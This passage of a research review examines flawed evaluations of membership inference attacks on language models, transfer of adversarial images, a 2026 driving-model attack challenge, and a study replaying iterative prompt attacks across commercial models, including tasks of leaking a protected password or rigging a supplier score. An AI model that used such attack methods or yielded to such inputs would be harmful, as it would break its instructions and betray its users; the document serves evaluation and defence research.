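According to *SoK*, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) was the first to point out the problem. In its experiments, attacks scored higher as the time gap between members and non-members grew. Meeus and colleagues then measured how well the text alone predicts membership. They trained a simple classifier on word counts from 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. On WikiMIA, its AUC was 0.988 for 32-token excerpts and 0.994 for 128-token excerpts. The most useful words were years, such as 2014 and 2023.

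Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, compared blind baselines with the best published attacks on eight datasets. For WikiMIA, they first tried a rule that uses only the latest date in the text. When each method wrongly flagged 5% of the non-members, the date rule found 52.3% of the members, the best published attack found 43.2%, and a classifier based on word counts found 94.7%.

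| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
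| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg (books) | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of these margins are tiny, and the comparison is not quite even, because many of the blind baselines learned from labelled examples and many of the attacks did not. So when a blind baseline beats an attack, that doesn't prove the attack relied on the same dates and words. But a blind baseline should score at chance, and on most of these datasets it scores far above chance. On those datasets, we can't tell from an attack's score whether it detected training exposure, or whether it does so better than another attack.

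### Repairs that leave or create a difference

Several of these datasets came from careful attempts to remove such differences. For the Gutenberg test, the creators matched member and non-member books by year of publication, from 1850 to 1910. But the two groups were added to the Project Gutenberg website at different times, and the website changed its standard introductory text in between. Meeus and colleagues obtained a blind AUC of 0.997 on the full books. After they cut the first and last tenth of each book, the AUC was still 0.889, partly because the later additions contained fewer old spellings and racial slurs.

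The creators of LAION-MI translated the non-member captions into English, trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and kept a subset that was hard for it to classify. The groups then looked alike on average. Das and colleagues found that rare characters still distinguished some members, since a few member captions contained Cyrillic letters or special spaces that the translation program rarely produced. They then extended the search to sequences of up to five characters and combined the most informative ones into a rule that identified 8.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

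Removing duplicates can make members and non-members differ even when the data were split at random. The Pile, a large public text collection, has randomly separated training and test sets. On its GitHub code, Meeus and colleagues measured a blind AUC of 0.507, close to chance. But programmers copy code so often that many test files overlap heavily with training files, which makes it unclear whether they count as non-members. The MIMIR benchmark therefore drops test files that share too much text with the training data. This raised the blind AUC on GitHub code to 0.679 under MIMIR's milder rule and to 0.860 under its stricter one.

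The increase comes from cleaning only the non-members. This removes commonly copied code from the non-members but leaves it among the members, so unusual code becomes a sign of non-membership. The Poisoned Chalice data have the same asymmetry, since only their non-members exclude near-duplicates of files in The Stack v2.

### Clean splits from the training order

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes both groups from the training data of a single model. This works for models whose developers have published the training data, the order in which it was used, and checkpoints saved during training.

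1. Before training, the developers cut the text into chunks of equal length, remove duplicates and shuffle the chunks.
2. The evaluators choose a checkpoint from before the end of the first pass through the data.
3. Chunks that the model saw before that checkpoint are members. Chunks scheduled for later are non-members.
4. The evaluators run each attack on the checkpoint, which has not yet seen the non-members.

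The developers shuffled the chunks, so their order was random and any duplicate removal applied to both groups. For Pythia, a family of open models trained on The Pile, Wang and colleagues used the checkpoint at step 97,000 of 143,000, near the end of the first pass.

They then checked the split with blind baselines. They represented the text in four ways, from plain word counts to the output of a small language model, and trained three kinds of classifier on 4,000 members and 4,000 non-members. On another 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the best classifier for each representation had an AUC between 0.490 and 0.505, with a standard error of about 0.013.

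Six attacks were then tested on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attacks were Loss, Min-K% Prob, Min-K%++, Zlib, ReCaLL and MoPe. Zlib compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. ReCaLL measures how the model's predictions change when it reads some other text first, and MoPe measures how they change after small random changes to its weights. All thirty AUCs were between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above chance.

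The one apparent exception could be due to chance. On the smallest model, MoPe found 2.5% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%, which is 2.5 times the chance rate. But the threshold for that figure depended on only ten of the 1,000 non-members. A useless method would do as well about once in 200 tries, and Wang and colleagues made thirty such measurements. On the largest model, MoPe found 0.6% of the members at the same false positive rate.

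These results rule out an AUC near the 0.74 that Min-K% Prob scored on WikiMIA, at least for models of this size. Meeus and colleagues reached the same conclusion for a larger Pythia model (6.9 billion parameters), using the mildly cleaned version of MIMIR without its GitHub files. The Pythia tests could still have missed an AUC of 0.52, and attacks could do better on some kinds of text than the average over The Pile suggests. Wang and colleagues mention GitHub code as a likely case.

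### Attacks that beat chance on controlled data

Language models can retain enough about individual texts for a membership inference attack to work, even when simpler attacks score near 0.5 on clean data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, using an attack that takes much more compute. They trained over 4,000 models on random subsets of one web collection, so members and non-members differed only by chance.

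They mainly studied LiRA, an attack that uses reference models, which are extra models trained in the same way as the target. For any given text x, about half of the reference models have x in their training data and half do not. The attacker records the loss on x in both groups and fits a probability distribution to each. With s for the target model's own loss on x, the membership score is

Λ(x) = p_in(s) / p_out(s),

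where p_in and p_out are the two fitted distributions. A high value means that the target behaves like the models that trained on x. The comparison is specific to each text, so a text that is easy for every model gains no advantage.

With 128 reference models, LiRA's AUC was 0.699 on a target with 85 million parameters and 0.553 on one with about a billion. The AUC did not fall steadily with size, since it was 0.547 at 489 million parameters and 0.654 at 604 million. Each target was trained on its data once, as is common for large models. When Hayes and colleagues halved the data for a 44-million-parameter model and trained on it twice, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

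Language models reveal something about their training data, but an attacker needs many additional models and suitable data to detect it. Even then, many of the attack's decisions about individual files depend on randomness in training. Hayes and colleagues found that a large number of these decisions were statistically no different from a coin flip, which makes the attack hard to use as evidence of whether a particular file was in the training data.

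Attacks that need less compute also beat chance in *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these benchmarks. It covers nine kinds of text used to train the open OLMo 2 models. For each kind, a search program selects members that match the non-members in length and word frequencies, and in date and quality where those are known. Blind baselines score between 0.48 and 0.52, while Zlib, the best attack that uses no labels, averages 0.68.

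Much of that comes from question sets written for teaching mathematics, where the more effective methods average 0.86, against 0.59 on everything else. On code, they average 0.59 for Python and 0.64 for Java, close to what the simple baselines achieved in the Poisoned Chalice final. Members in some categories appear several times in the training data, which should make them easier to detect than text that appears only once.

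The blind check in *OLMo-Detect* is weaker evidence than the one in *CheckMIABench*. Shi and colleagues chose members whose word frequencies matched those of the non-members, then tested the match with a classifier that uses only words. This made a low score likely even if the two groups still differed in phrasing or layout. The shuffled training order in *CheckMIABench* balances phrasing and layout as well.

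Shi and colleagues also built a version without the matching, to see how much leakage changes the scores. On mathematical web pages, the Loss attack's AUC rose by 0.29 and Zlib's fell by 0.31. If Loss were the new method and Zlib the baseline, leakage alone would have increased the measured gain by 0.60. Leakage can therefore change which method appears best.

### Licence headers and near-duplicates in code

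In code datasets, non-members can be easier to identify when they differ clearly from the training data. A TU Delft study tested Min-K% Prob on 50,000 member files and 84,000 non-members, using StarCoder2-3B, Mellum-4B and SmolLM3-3B. Of the non-members, 34,000 were near-duplicates, meaning files at least 70% similar to something in the training data but not identical to it. The AUC against distinct non-members averaged 0.765 across the three models and reached 0.79 on Mellum. Against near-duplicates, it averaged 0.638 and fell as low as 0.62.

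Most of the difference between members and non-members was in the first 32 tokens, where programmers usually put the licence notice. Removing these headers lowered the AUC by 0.072 on average, and to 0.539 against near-duplicates. Common licence notices appear in thousands of training files, so a model may predict one easily even if it was not trained on the file that contains it. Min-K% Prob can therefore separate members from non-members if members are more likely to open with a familiar notice.

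PAC, another of the competition's baselines, has a related weakness. *An Exploratory Study Into Polarized Augment Calibration for Membership Inference* found that PAC detected near-duplicates of training files almost as well as the training files themselves. That may be good enough for checking whether a model has effectively seen a test question, since a near-copy can help the model just as much, but it makes PAC a poor basis for claiming that a developer used one specific file.

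### The Poisoned Chalice keyword filter

The Poisoned Chalice organisers knew about these problems, so they kept only the files misclassified by a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a file but ignores their order. Katzy and colleagues conclude that keywords alone could no longer distinguish the two groups.

Discarding the files that a classifier labels correctly may not remove the giveaway. For example, if the word "copyright" occurs in 40 of 50 members and 10 of 50 non-members, a classifier that labels files with the word as members and the rest as non-members is right on 80 of the 100 files. The filter discards those 80, leaving 10 members without the word and 10 non-members with it. The word now appears only in non-members, so reversing the classifier's predictions gives the right answer for all 20 remaining files.

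A real classifier adds up weights for thousands of words and labels a file as a member if the total exceeds a threshold. After the filter, every remaining member has a total below the threshold and every remaining non-member has one above it. If a single classifier with one threshold did the selection, its reversed totals would separate the remaining files perfectly, with an AUC of 1. A method trained on labelled files could still learn the combination of words that separates them, even if the files look balanced word by word.

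The claim that the competition's files contain such a reversed cue is an inference from how the organisers built them. Katzy and colleagues report no blind baseline for the filtered files. However, Jónsson (2026), one of the students who wrote the competition's baseline programs, tested the same kind of filter on related data in *Evaluating SURP MIA performance on code samples*. He applied it repeatedly to Java files from The Heap, some of which were also in The Stack v2. After each round, he scored both the original classifier and a new one trained on the remaining files.

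| Files | Number | AUC of original classifier | AUC of retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 50,000 | 0.915 | 0.915 |
| After one round | 6,836 | 0.217 | 0.874 |
| After two rounds | 1,224 | 0.647 | 0.890 |

After one round of filtering, the original classifier ranked most of the files the wrong way round. Reversing its ranking would give an AUC of 0.783 without retraining. (A classifier scored on exactly its own errors would have an AUC of 0, so the one in the table presumably differed slightly from the one that chose the files.) A newly trained classifier did almost as well as before the filter.

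Jónsson's explanation is that the two groups differ in so many ways that every round leaves other words to learn from. That may be part of it, but each round may also reverse the cue. This would explain why the original classifier worked in its original direction again after the second round, in which the filter removed the files that the retrained classifier got right.

The filter also lowered the attacks' scores. On StarCoder2-3B, the AUC of Min-K% Prob fell from 0.693 on all the files to 0.547 after one round. If the attack had been benefiting from the same words as the classifier, the reversed cue would now work against it. The filter would therefore tend to hurt methods that always treat predictable text as a sign of membership, such as Loss and Min-K% Prob, and help methods that learn from labels whether predictable text suggests membership or non-membership.

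The competition's final scores fit this pattern. SERSEM, the only entry known to learn from labels, scored far above every other entry, and its probes use averages of the model's activations, which probably carry information about the words in a file. Its lead could equally be explained by the probes being better at detecting membership. SERSEM's AUC of 0.77 is also well short of the perfect separation that the reversed cue might offer, so it cannot have exploited such a cue fully, if at all.

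A new blind baseline could settle much of this. Researchers could train a bag-of-words classifier on the released training split, tune it on the released test split, and have the organisers score it once on the withheld files. With 25,000 files, the standard error at chance would be about 0.004, so even an AUC of 0.52 would be distinguishable from chance. A score near 0.77 would mean that SERSEM's result provides no evidence of membership detection. A score near 0.5 would make the reversed cue an unlikely explanation for that result, although other cues, such as layout, could still explain it. Anyone can already run a version of this test on the released splits.

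A stricter control would train SERSEM's probes on the activations of a language model that had never seen The Stack v2. Those activations could not contain information about which files were members, so any AUC above 0.5 would have to come from differences between member and non-member files. This control would also detect cues that word counts miss.

Testing on the competition's withheld files could not reveal this problem, because the organisers had built them in the same way as the released ones, with the same leak. On a split like the one in *CheckMIABench*, where members are chosen at random, a method that relied on the reversed cue would fall to about 0.5.

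## Adversarial images tuned to one model

An adversarial image is a picture with small changes that make a model misread it, but people still see the same thing. An attacker who can't inspect the target model often makes the image on a surrogate model, then tries it on the target. With adversarial images, a change of model can turn a large gain into a loss, whereas SERSEM's gain in the Poisoned Chalice competition shrank by at most 0.036 when the organisers changed the model.

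### Why more optimisation can lower transfer

Making an adversarial image is an optimisation problem. Let x be the original image, y its correct label and x* the altered image. The loss J(x*, y) is high when the surrogate gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker tries to

maximise J(x*, y), subject to |x*ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

where ε limits how far each value may move. The attacker really wants a high loss on the target model, but can't calculate that without access to it.

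Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared two standard ways of solving this problem. The one-step method calculates once which direction to move each pixel to raise the loss, then moves it by the full ε. The iterative method takes smaller steps and recalculates the directions after each one. On 1,000 photographs, with Inception v3 as the surrogate, the one-step method fooled the surrogate 72.3% of the time and the iterative method every time. On three other image classifiers, the iterative method did worse, succeeding 19.6% of the time on average, compared with 26.6% for the one-step method.

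One can picture the surrogate's loss as having a part that other classifiers share and a part specific to the surrogate. Early steps raise both. Later steps can raise the shared part less, so they increase the loss mainly through the part specific to the surrogate. Because no pixel's value can change by more than ε, some of these later changes undo earlier ones that also worked on other models. This fits another of Dong and colleagues' results, in which the iterative method's success on the other classifiers gradually fell as they increased the number of steps from one to ten.

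The reversal is common but not universal. Dong and colleagues used each of four classifiers as the surrogate and tested the images on the other three. The iterative method transferred better in two of the twelve pairings. Overfitting may not be the only cause. The one-step method changes nearly every pixel by the full amount allowed, whereas the iterative method's small steps can partly cancel out, and larger changes may transfer better simply because they are larger. Dong and colleagues mention the size of the changes as a possible reason for their method's success, but their tests don't separate it from overfitting.

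### The image as trained parameters

Dong and colleagues' method adds momentum, which means that each step follows a running total of the directions from all the steps so far, so a direction that appears only briefly has less influence. They compare making an adversarial image with training a model, and *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) develops the comparison. The image corresponds to the parameters that training adjusts, the surrogate to the training data, and the other models to the test data. Transfer then corresponds to generalisation, and an attack made on one surrogate resembles a model trained on a single example.

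If the analogy holds, more surrogates should help in the way that more training data does. Dong and colleagues tested this by withholding each of the four classifiers in turn and making the images on the other three together. The iterative method's average success on the withheld classifier rose from 24.2% with one surrogate to 57.8% with three, while the one-step method's rose only from 28.6% to 40.1%. With three surrogates, the iterative method transferred better than the one-step method, as one would expect if overfitting to a single model had caused much of the original drop in success.

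Lin and colleagues borrowed two other ideas from training. They replaced ordinary momentum with Nesterov momentum, which calculates the gradient for each step at the point where the accumulated direction is leading. They also optimised each image over several copies with scaled-down pixel values. Scaling within a certain range hardly changes a classifier's loss, so each copy acts like a slightly different surrogate.

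The table shows success rates in per cent for images made on Inception v3. The 2017 rows come from Dong and colleagues and the 2019 rows from Lin and colleagues. The ResNet in the last column has 152 layers in the 2017 rows and 101 in the 2019 rows.

| Method | Surrogate | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (2017) | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| Iterative (2017) | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
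| Momentum (2017) | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |
| One step (2019) | 67.1 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| Iterative (2019) | 99.9 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 15.3 |
| Nesterov (2019) | 100.0 | 52.6 | 51.4 | 41.0 |
| Nesterov with scaled copies (2019) | 100.0 | 76.0 | 73.3 | 67.6 |

The last two methods both score 100% on the surrogate, but their average scores on the other classifiers differ by 24 points. An average that includes the surrogate can also hide a loss of transfer. Lin and colleagues report averages over seven models, including the surrogate, of 24.0% for the one-step method and 23.8% for the iterative method. Without the surrogate, the averages are about 17% and 11%.

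The analogy is imperfect because test data in machine learning are usually drawn at random from the same source as the training data, while these target models are not a random sample of all classifiers. Two of the three in the table belong to the same Inception family as the surrogate, so success on them is weak evidence of success on a very different design.

### Momentum on newer models

Vision transformers appeared after Dong and colleagues had published, so nobody could have tuned the original momentum method to them. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reran the older methods with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Their targets included four vision transformers and three other convolutional networks, the older kind of classifier.

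Averaged over these seven targets, the one-step method succeeded 28.5% of the time, the iterative method 19.6%, momentum 34.3% and Nesterov momentum 37.6%. The one-step method again beat the iterative method, and momentum again beat both. Momentum's gain over the one-step method was 5.8 percentage points (6.8 on the transformers alone), compared with 17.6 in the 2017 experiment. The surrogate and the targets both differed from those in 2017, so the smaller gain does not show that anyone had overfitted.

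Some later methods did worse than momentum. When Wang and colleagues averaged results over thirteen models and defences, including the surrogate, momentum scored 38.3%, while three later methods by other researchers scored 31.4%, 32.3% and 36.3%. Another later method, GRA, scored 67.9%, so the field has also made progress.

### Stronger baselines and equal computation

A new method can beat a weak baseline without adding anything to a strong one. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) built TA-Bench to check for this in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. They implemented more than 30 attacks and tested them on 5,000 photographs, using ten models as both surrogates and targets. TA-Bench measures how accurately the target models classify the altered images, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. A method's gain is how much further it lowers accuracy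 than the baseline does.

Li and colleagues first used the simple iterative attack as the baseline, which left the targets with 91.6% accuracy on average. They then searched for a stronger baseline and chose a combination of momentum and several random alterations of the image, such as noise and shifts. This combination alone lowered accuracy to 42.4%. They reran the other methods on top of it, and the results below are for images made on ResNet-50.

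| Method | Gain over the simple baseline (points) | Gain over the strong baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RFA | 40.3 | −7.3 |
| DRA | 39.2 | −15.4 |
| MoreBayesian | 24.4 | 8.6 |
| NAA | 17.5 | −2.3 |
| SGM | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| LGV | 13.0 | 3.9 |

RFA and DRA, which retrain the surrogate, had by far the largest gains over the simple baseline, but they made the attack worse when added to the strong baseline. Among methods that target the surrogate's internal layers, NAA had the best average across all ten surrogates with the simple baseline, but its gain also disappeared with the strong one. MoreBayesian, SGM and LGV kept part of their gains.

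Some shrinkage was inevitable, because the strong baseline leaves less accuracy to remove. MoreBayesian removed 28% of the accuracy left by the simple baseline and 24% of that left by the strong one, so its relative gain shrank only a little.

A few gains were larger over the strong baseline than over the simple one. With DeiT-B as the surrogate, SE, a method for transformer models, gained 1.1 points over the simple baseline and 18.0 over the strong one. With ViT-B, which has the same architecture but different training, SE made the strong baseline 3.2 points worse. A result from one surrogate would therefore not have reliably shown how well SE works in general.

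Extra computation can also account for a gain. Three methods, IR, VT and TAIG, average the surrogate's gradients (the directions that raise its loss) over several randomly altered copies of the image at each step. VT computes 20 gradients per step, while a simple attack computes one. When Li and colleagues gave plain baselines the same kinds of random alteration and the same number of gradient calculations, the baselines beat all three methods. The reported improvements probably came mostly from this averaging, rather than from the ideas the methods' developers had credited.

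In the 2026 image benchmark by Wang and colleagues, VT combined with momentum still leads ordinary momentum by 52.7% to 38.3%. But the benchmark gives each attack the same number of steps, and VT uses more computation per step, so this lead doesn't contradict the result from TA-Bench.

TA-Bench also found no clear benefit from either of Lin and colleagues' two ideas. Within the strong baseline, the targets' accuracy was 42.45% with Nesterov momentum and 42.46% with ordinary momentum, a negligible difference. Adding scaled copies to the best combination weakened the attack, raising the targets' accuracy from 42.4% to 43.1%. Li and colleagues suspect that combining so many alterations made the images too unlike ordinary pictures. But they used one altered copy per step, while Lin and colleagues had used five, so scaling may still help an attacker with enough computing power for the extra calculations.

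### Settings chosen on the target models

Attacks that use the same amount of computation may still be tuned unequally. Dong and colleagues tried 21 values of the setting that controls momentum, found that about 1.0 worked best on the classifiers other than the surrogate, and then reported results on those same classifiers. By the definitions used here, these supposedly unseen classifiers were part of the development set.

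The selection bias from this search was small compared with the gain. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a success rate is at most 1.6 points, and choosing the best of 21 values can inflate the expected score by no more than about 3.9 points. The momentum method beat the plain iterative method, which is the same method with the momentum setting at zero, by 24.5 points. This limit on the bias accounts only for chance variation in the images, and the chosen value could still have suited those particular classifiers.

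Better evidence comes from a contest at the NIPS machine learning conference in 2017, where the organisers ran every attack against defences submitted by other teams. Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks. The contest report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), repeats their explanation that the iterative method overfits, but that passage is the team's own description of its method, so it is not independent support.

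Li and colleagues tuned every method on 500 photographs that they did not use for the final scores, but they chose the settings by attacking the same ten models that served as the main targets. To check the effect, they ran the attacks on fifteen further models and reached nearly the same conclusions. The one exception was that LinBP became the strongest method with ConvNeXt as the surrogate, after being only 0.2 points behind the leader on the original ten models. These results suggest that tuning on the targets had not determined the ranking, but they do not show how much it had improved the scores. Measuring that would require tuning each method again without the targets.

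Giving every method the same settings does not replace tuning each one fairly. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), which tested commercial image services, limits its conclusions about attack methods to the settings it used. To keep the comparison even, it fixed one parameter of a well-known attack at zero, although a larger value might have worked better for an attacker.

The choice of targets can matter more than any of these settings. GAPF, an attack that trains a separate network to produce the images, used ResNet-152 as its surrogate in TA-Bench. It reduced the accuracy of three older convolutional networks to between 6% and 15%, while two vision transformers kept about 86%. On the older networks alone, GAPF would have looked almost as good as the strong baseline, but across all ten targets it left accuracy at 52.9%, compared with 31.1% for the baseline.

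### The CVPR 2026 challenge on driving models

A contest at a workshop of the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference added a hidden target model halfway through. Its organisers and several participants describe it in Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge*. The targets were models that answer questions about road scenes. Each scene had pictures from six cameras on a car and questions about topics such as nearby objects, collision risk and what the car should do next. Teams could alter the pictures and add text to the end of a question to make the models answer wrongly.

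The score rewarded wrong answers and penalised visible changes and added text. For each question it was

Score = (100 − C) × S × 0.99ᴸ,

where C is the correctness of the answer from 0 to 100, as judged by a language model, S is the average similarity of the altered pictures to the originals from 0 to 1, and L is the number of added characters. Suppose an answer gets 40 for correctness and the pictures keep a similarity of 0.93. The score is 55.8 without added text and 53.1 with five added characters. The organisers averaged the scores over the questions in each scene and then over the scenes.

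Phase I used 200 scenes and one known model, DriveLM-Agent. Phase II used 200 new scenes and averaged the scores from DriveLM-Agent and a hidden model, which the organisers later identified as Dolphins. The table lists the ten highest-scoring teams of Phase II. Its ranks include two teams, marked with an asterisk, that the organisers later excluded for not submitting a technical report.

| Team | Phase I score | Phase I rank | Phase II score | Phase II rank | Change in score |
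|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-CAS | 52.02 | 5 | 76.63 | 1 | +24.61 |
| team_tong | 40.87 | 18 | 75.93 | 2 | +35.06 |
| team_Xuzhenyu* | 56.39 | 2 | 72.32 | 3 | +15.93 |
| WZBC_AbeLiuXL | 53.92 | 4 | 71.19 | 4 | +17.27 |
| JNU_AdvML | 56.13 | 3 | 69.26 | 5 | +13.13 |
| team_hymeng | 56.81 | 1 | 60.63 | 6 | +3.82 |
| team_jielongzhao* | 50.16 | 6 | 56.07 | 7 | +5.91 |
| Diamond_AI | 43.27 | 14 | 54.58 | 8 | +11.31 |
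| team_YZH_0.0 | 44.34 | 12 | 54.23 | 9 | +9.89 |
| suibianwanwan | 46.52 | 8 | 52.47 | 10 | +5.95 |

All ten scores rose, partly because the table lists only teams that did well in Phase II. Seven more teams appear in the top 20 of both phases. Three gained about 4 to 6 points, and four lost between 0.6 and 8.6. All seventeen teams together gained an average of 8.4 points. The correlation between their ranks in the two phases is 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Without team_tong it is 0.73, so that one team accounts for much of the apparent change in order.

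### What changed besides the model

The higher scores do not show that the attacks transferred easily, because the hidden model may have given more wrong answers even without an attack. Team_hymeng submitted unaltered pictures and questions in Phase II and still scored 36.71, but Zhang and colleagues give no equivalent figure for Phase I. They also do not give separate scores for the two models, so a Phase II score of 60.63 could come from about 61 on each model, or from 85 on DriveLM-Agent and 36 on Dolphins.

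The teams also had time to improve their methods between the phases. Team_tong's results come closest to separating the effect of these improvements from that of the new test conditions. Its Phase I attack scored 40.87. Its first Phase II version was similar but used half as many optimisation steps, and it scored 45.90. This suggests that the new scenes and the hidden model together raised the attack's score by about 5 points. The other 30 points of the team's rise came from four later revisions.

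Team_hymeng's score rose, but it fell from first place to sixth because other teams improved more. The drop does not indicate overfitting to the known model, since the team's Phase II method placed short, readable phrases in the pictures and did not optimise against DriveLM-Agent's internal calculations. MR-CAS, the winner, also placed visible text in the pictures and left the questions unchanged.

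Some of team_tong's settings may have overfitted. The team compared variants using its own local score before submitting them. Two variants scored 84.23 and 86.58 locally, a difference of 2.35 points, but 62.37 and 75.93 on the official leaderboard, a difference of 13.56. Team_tong believes the first variant scored poorly on the leaderboard because it gave too much weight to one type of question, which overspecialised it on the known model. This explanation is uncertain because the two variants differed in several weights and in the added text. The team also notes that its local measure treated short wrong answers differently from the official judge, and a change in the scoring rule can erase an attack's lead even if the attack transfers well.

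WZBC_AbeLiuXL's records have a similar problem. The team lists its official score after adding each component, and credits the largest increase, from 53.92 to 62.26, to a better choice of questions to attack. But 53.92 is also its final Phase I score. If the list moves from Phase I to Phase II at that point, the 8.34-point increase includes the effect of new scenes and a second model.

The hidden model, Dolphins, was also only partly withheld. Teams could submit twice a day during the 20 days of Phase II, and every official score included the result on Dolphins. Team_hymeng used these scores to compare text sizes, and team_tong used them to track its progress through five versions. The organisers based the final ranking on the same scenes and models, so by the end both had become part of the development set. For future contests, Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing separate validation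 scores for each part of the measure, including transfer between models, and reserving some hidden scenes and models for the final ranking.

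## Prompt attacks developed against one language model

A prompt attack is text that leads a language model to break its instructions or safety rules. Like an adversarial image made on a surrogate, it may exploit a weakness that other models don't have. Researchers can test this by sending the successful text unchanged to another model.

### Replaying 62 successful attacks

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, ran this test with three commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took the attacks from an earlier part of the study, in which each model had attacked all three, including itself, in 21 simulated tasks. In one task, the defending model rates suppliers, and the attack succeeds if a particular supplier gets a security score of at least 70. In each contest, which they call a battle, the attacking model writes part of the input, reads the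 response and tries again, up to 15 times. The defending model has no memory of earlier attempts. The attackers won 108 of the 945 battles (11.4%).

The attackers won mostly by learning from the target's responses. They succeeded on the first attempt in only 3 of the 945 battles. In a separate test on three tasks, attackers won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the responses, but none of 36 when they couldn't, even with the same number of attempts. So most of the successful inputs were developed against one particular target model.

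For the replay, Jain and colleagues used the 62 successful battles that had complete records and met a conservative definition of success. They saved each battle's inputs in order, up to the one that succeeded. They ran every sequence three times on each of the three models, stopping a run at the first success.

| Sequences found against | Runs won on Opus 4.6 | Runs won on GPT-5.4 | Runs won on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
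|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (12 sequences) | 16 of 36 (44%) | 5 of 36 (14%) | 3 of 36 (8%) |
| GPT-5.4 (12 sequences) | 1 of 36 (3%) | 25 of 36 (69%) | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (38 sequences) | 3 of 114 (3%) | 6 of 114 (5%) | 84 of 114 (74%) |

The sequences succeeded in 125 of 186 runs on the model they had originally worked on (67.2%, 95% interval 58.1% to 75.8%). They succeeded in 44 of 372 runs on the other two models (11.8%, 95% interval 7.3% to 17.2%). Jain and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling whole sequences, since three runs of one sequence are not independent.

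A third of the runs on the original target failed, although the same inputs had already beaten the same model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an input can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Jain and colleagues also kept only sequences that had succeeded once, and some of those successes were lucky. Let p be the probability that a given sequence succeeds on a single run. The sequence enters the selected group with probability p and then succeeds again with probability p, so the expected success rate of the selected group on a new run is

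E[p²] / E[p],

where the averages cover all the sequences that the attackers tried. Suppose half of all sequences succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The original success rate is 50%, and the sequences that succeeded once will succeed again 82% of the time. The rate reaches 100% only if every sequence either always works or never does.

The providers' changes to their models between the battles and the replay may also have lowered the 67.2% figure. The definition of success can't have lowered it, because the same definition applied to the original successes. The replay also gave the sequences a small advantage by retrying inputs that had failed early in a battle.

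The loss on other models should therefore be measured from 67.2%. Even that comparison exaggerates the loss somewhat, because Gemini, the easiest model to beat, was the target in 114 of the 186 same-target runs but in only 72 of the 372 others. If each target has equal weight, the success rate is 62.5% for sequences found on that target and 16.8% for sequences found on another model, which reduces the difference from 55 percentage points to 46.

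The replay had no competing method, so these are success rates rather than gains. Fresh attacks on the same models provide a rough baseline. In the original battles, attackers beat Opus 7.9% of the time, GPT-5.4 9.5% and Gemini 16.8%. Sequences found on other models succeeded 2.7%, 7.3% and 40.3% of the time, respectively. On Opus and GPT-5.4, an attack that had already beaten another model did no better than a new one. The comparison is uneven, because the replayed sequences came only from tasks in which some attack had worked, but they also had to meet the more conservative definition of success. Under a broader check, 152 of the same 945 battles count as successes instead of 108, and an earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gave rates of 8.3% to 19.0% for the three models.

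### Transfer mostly in one direction

More than half of the successes on other models came from one pairing. Sequences found against GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 runs (72%), about as often as they did against GPT-5.4 itself. Sequences found against Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114 runs. Without the GPT-5.4-to-Gemini pairing, the success rate on other models falls to 5.4%. The 72% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 sequences (95% interval 47% to 94%).

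Attacks did not always carry over from harder targets to easier ones. Opus lost the fewest of the original battles, and Gemini lost more than GPT-5.4, but the sequences that had beaten Opus succeeded on Gemini in only 3 of 36 runs.

The models have different weaknesses. In a follow-up with 60 battles per model and task, attackers tried to make the defending model accept a conference paper that it should have rejected. They succeeded 26 times against Gemini, once against GPT-5.4 and never against Opus. In another task, the model had to protect an earlier user's password, and attackers succeeded 30 times against Opus, six times against GPT-5.4 and three times against Gemini.

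This makes the 11.8% hard to interpret. A sequence may fail on a new model because the attacker overfitted its wording to the old one, or because the new model resists almost any attack in that task. In the original battles, 19 of Gemini's 53 losses came in four tasks where neither of the other models lost. Comparing replayed sequences with fresh attacks on the same model, task by task, would help separate the two explanations, but Jain and colleagues report the replay results only by model.

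### Security Arena: new scenarios, same model

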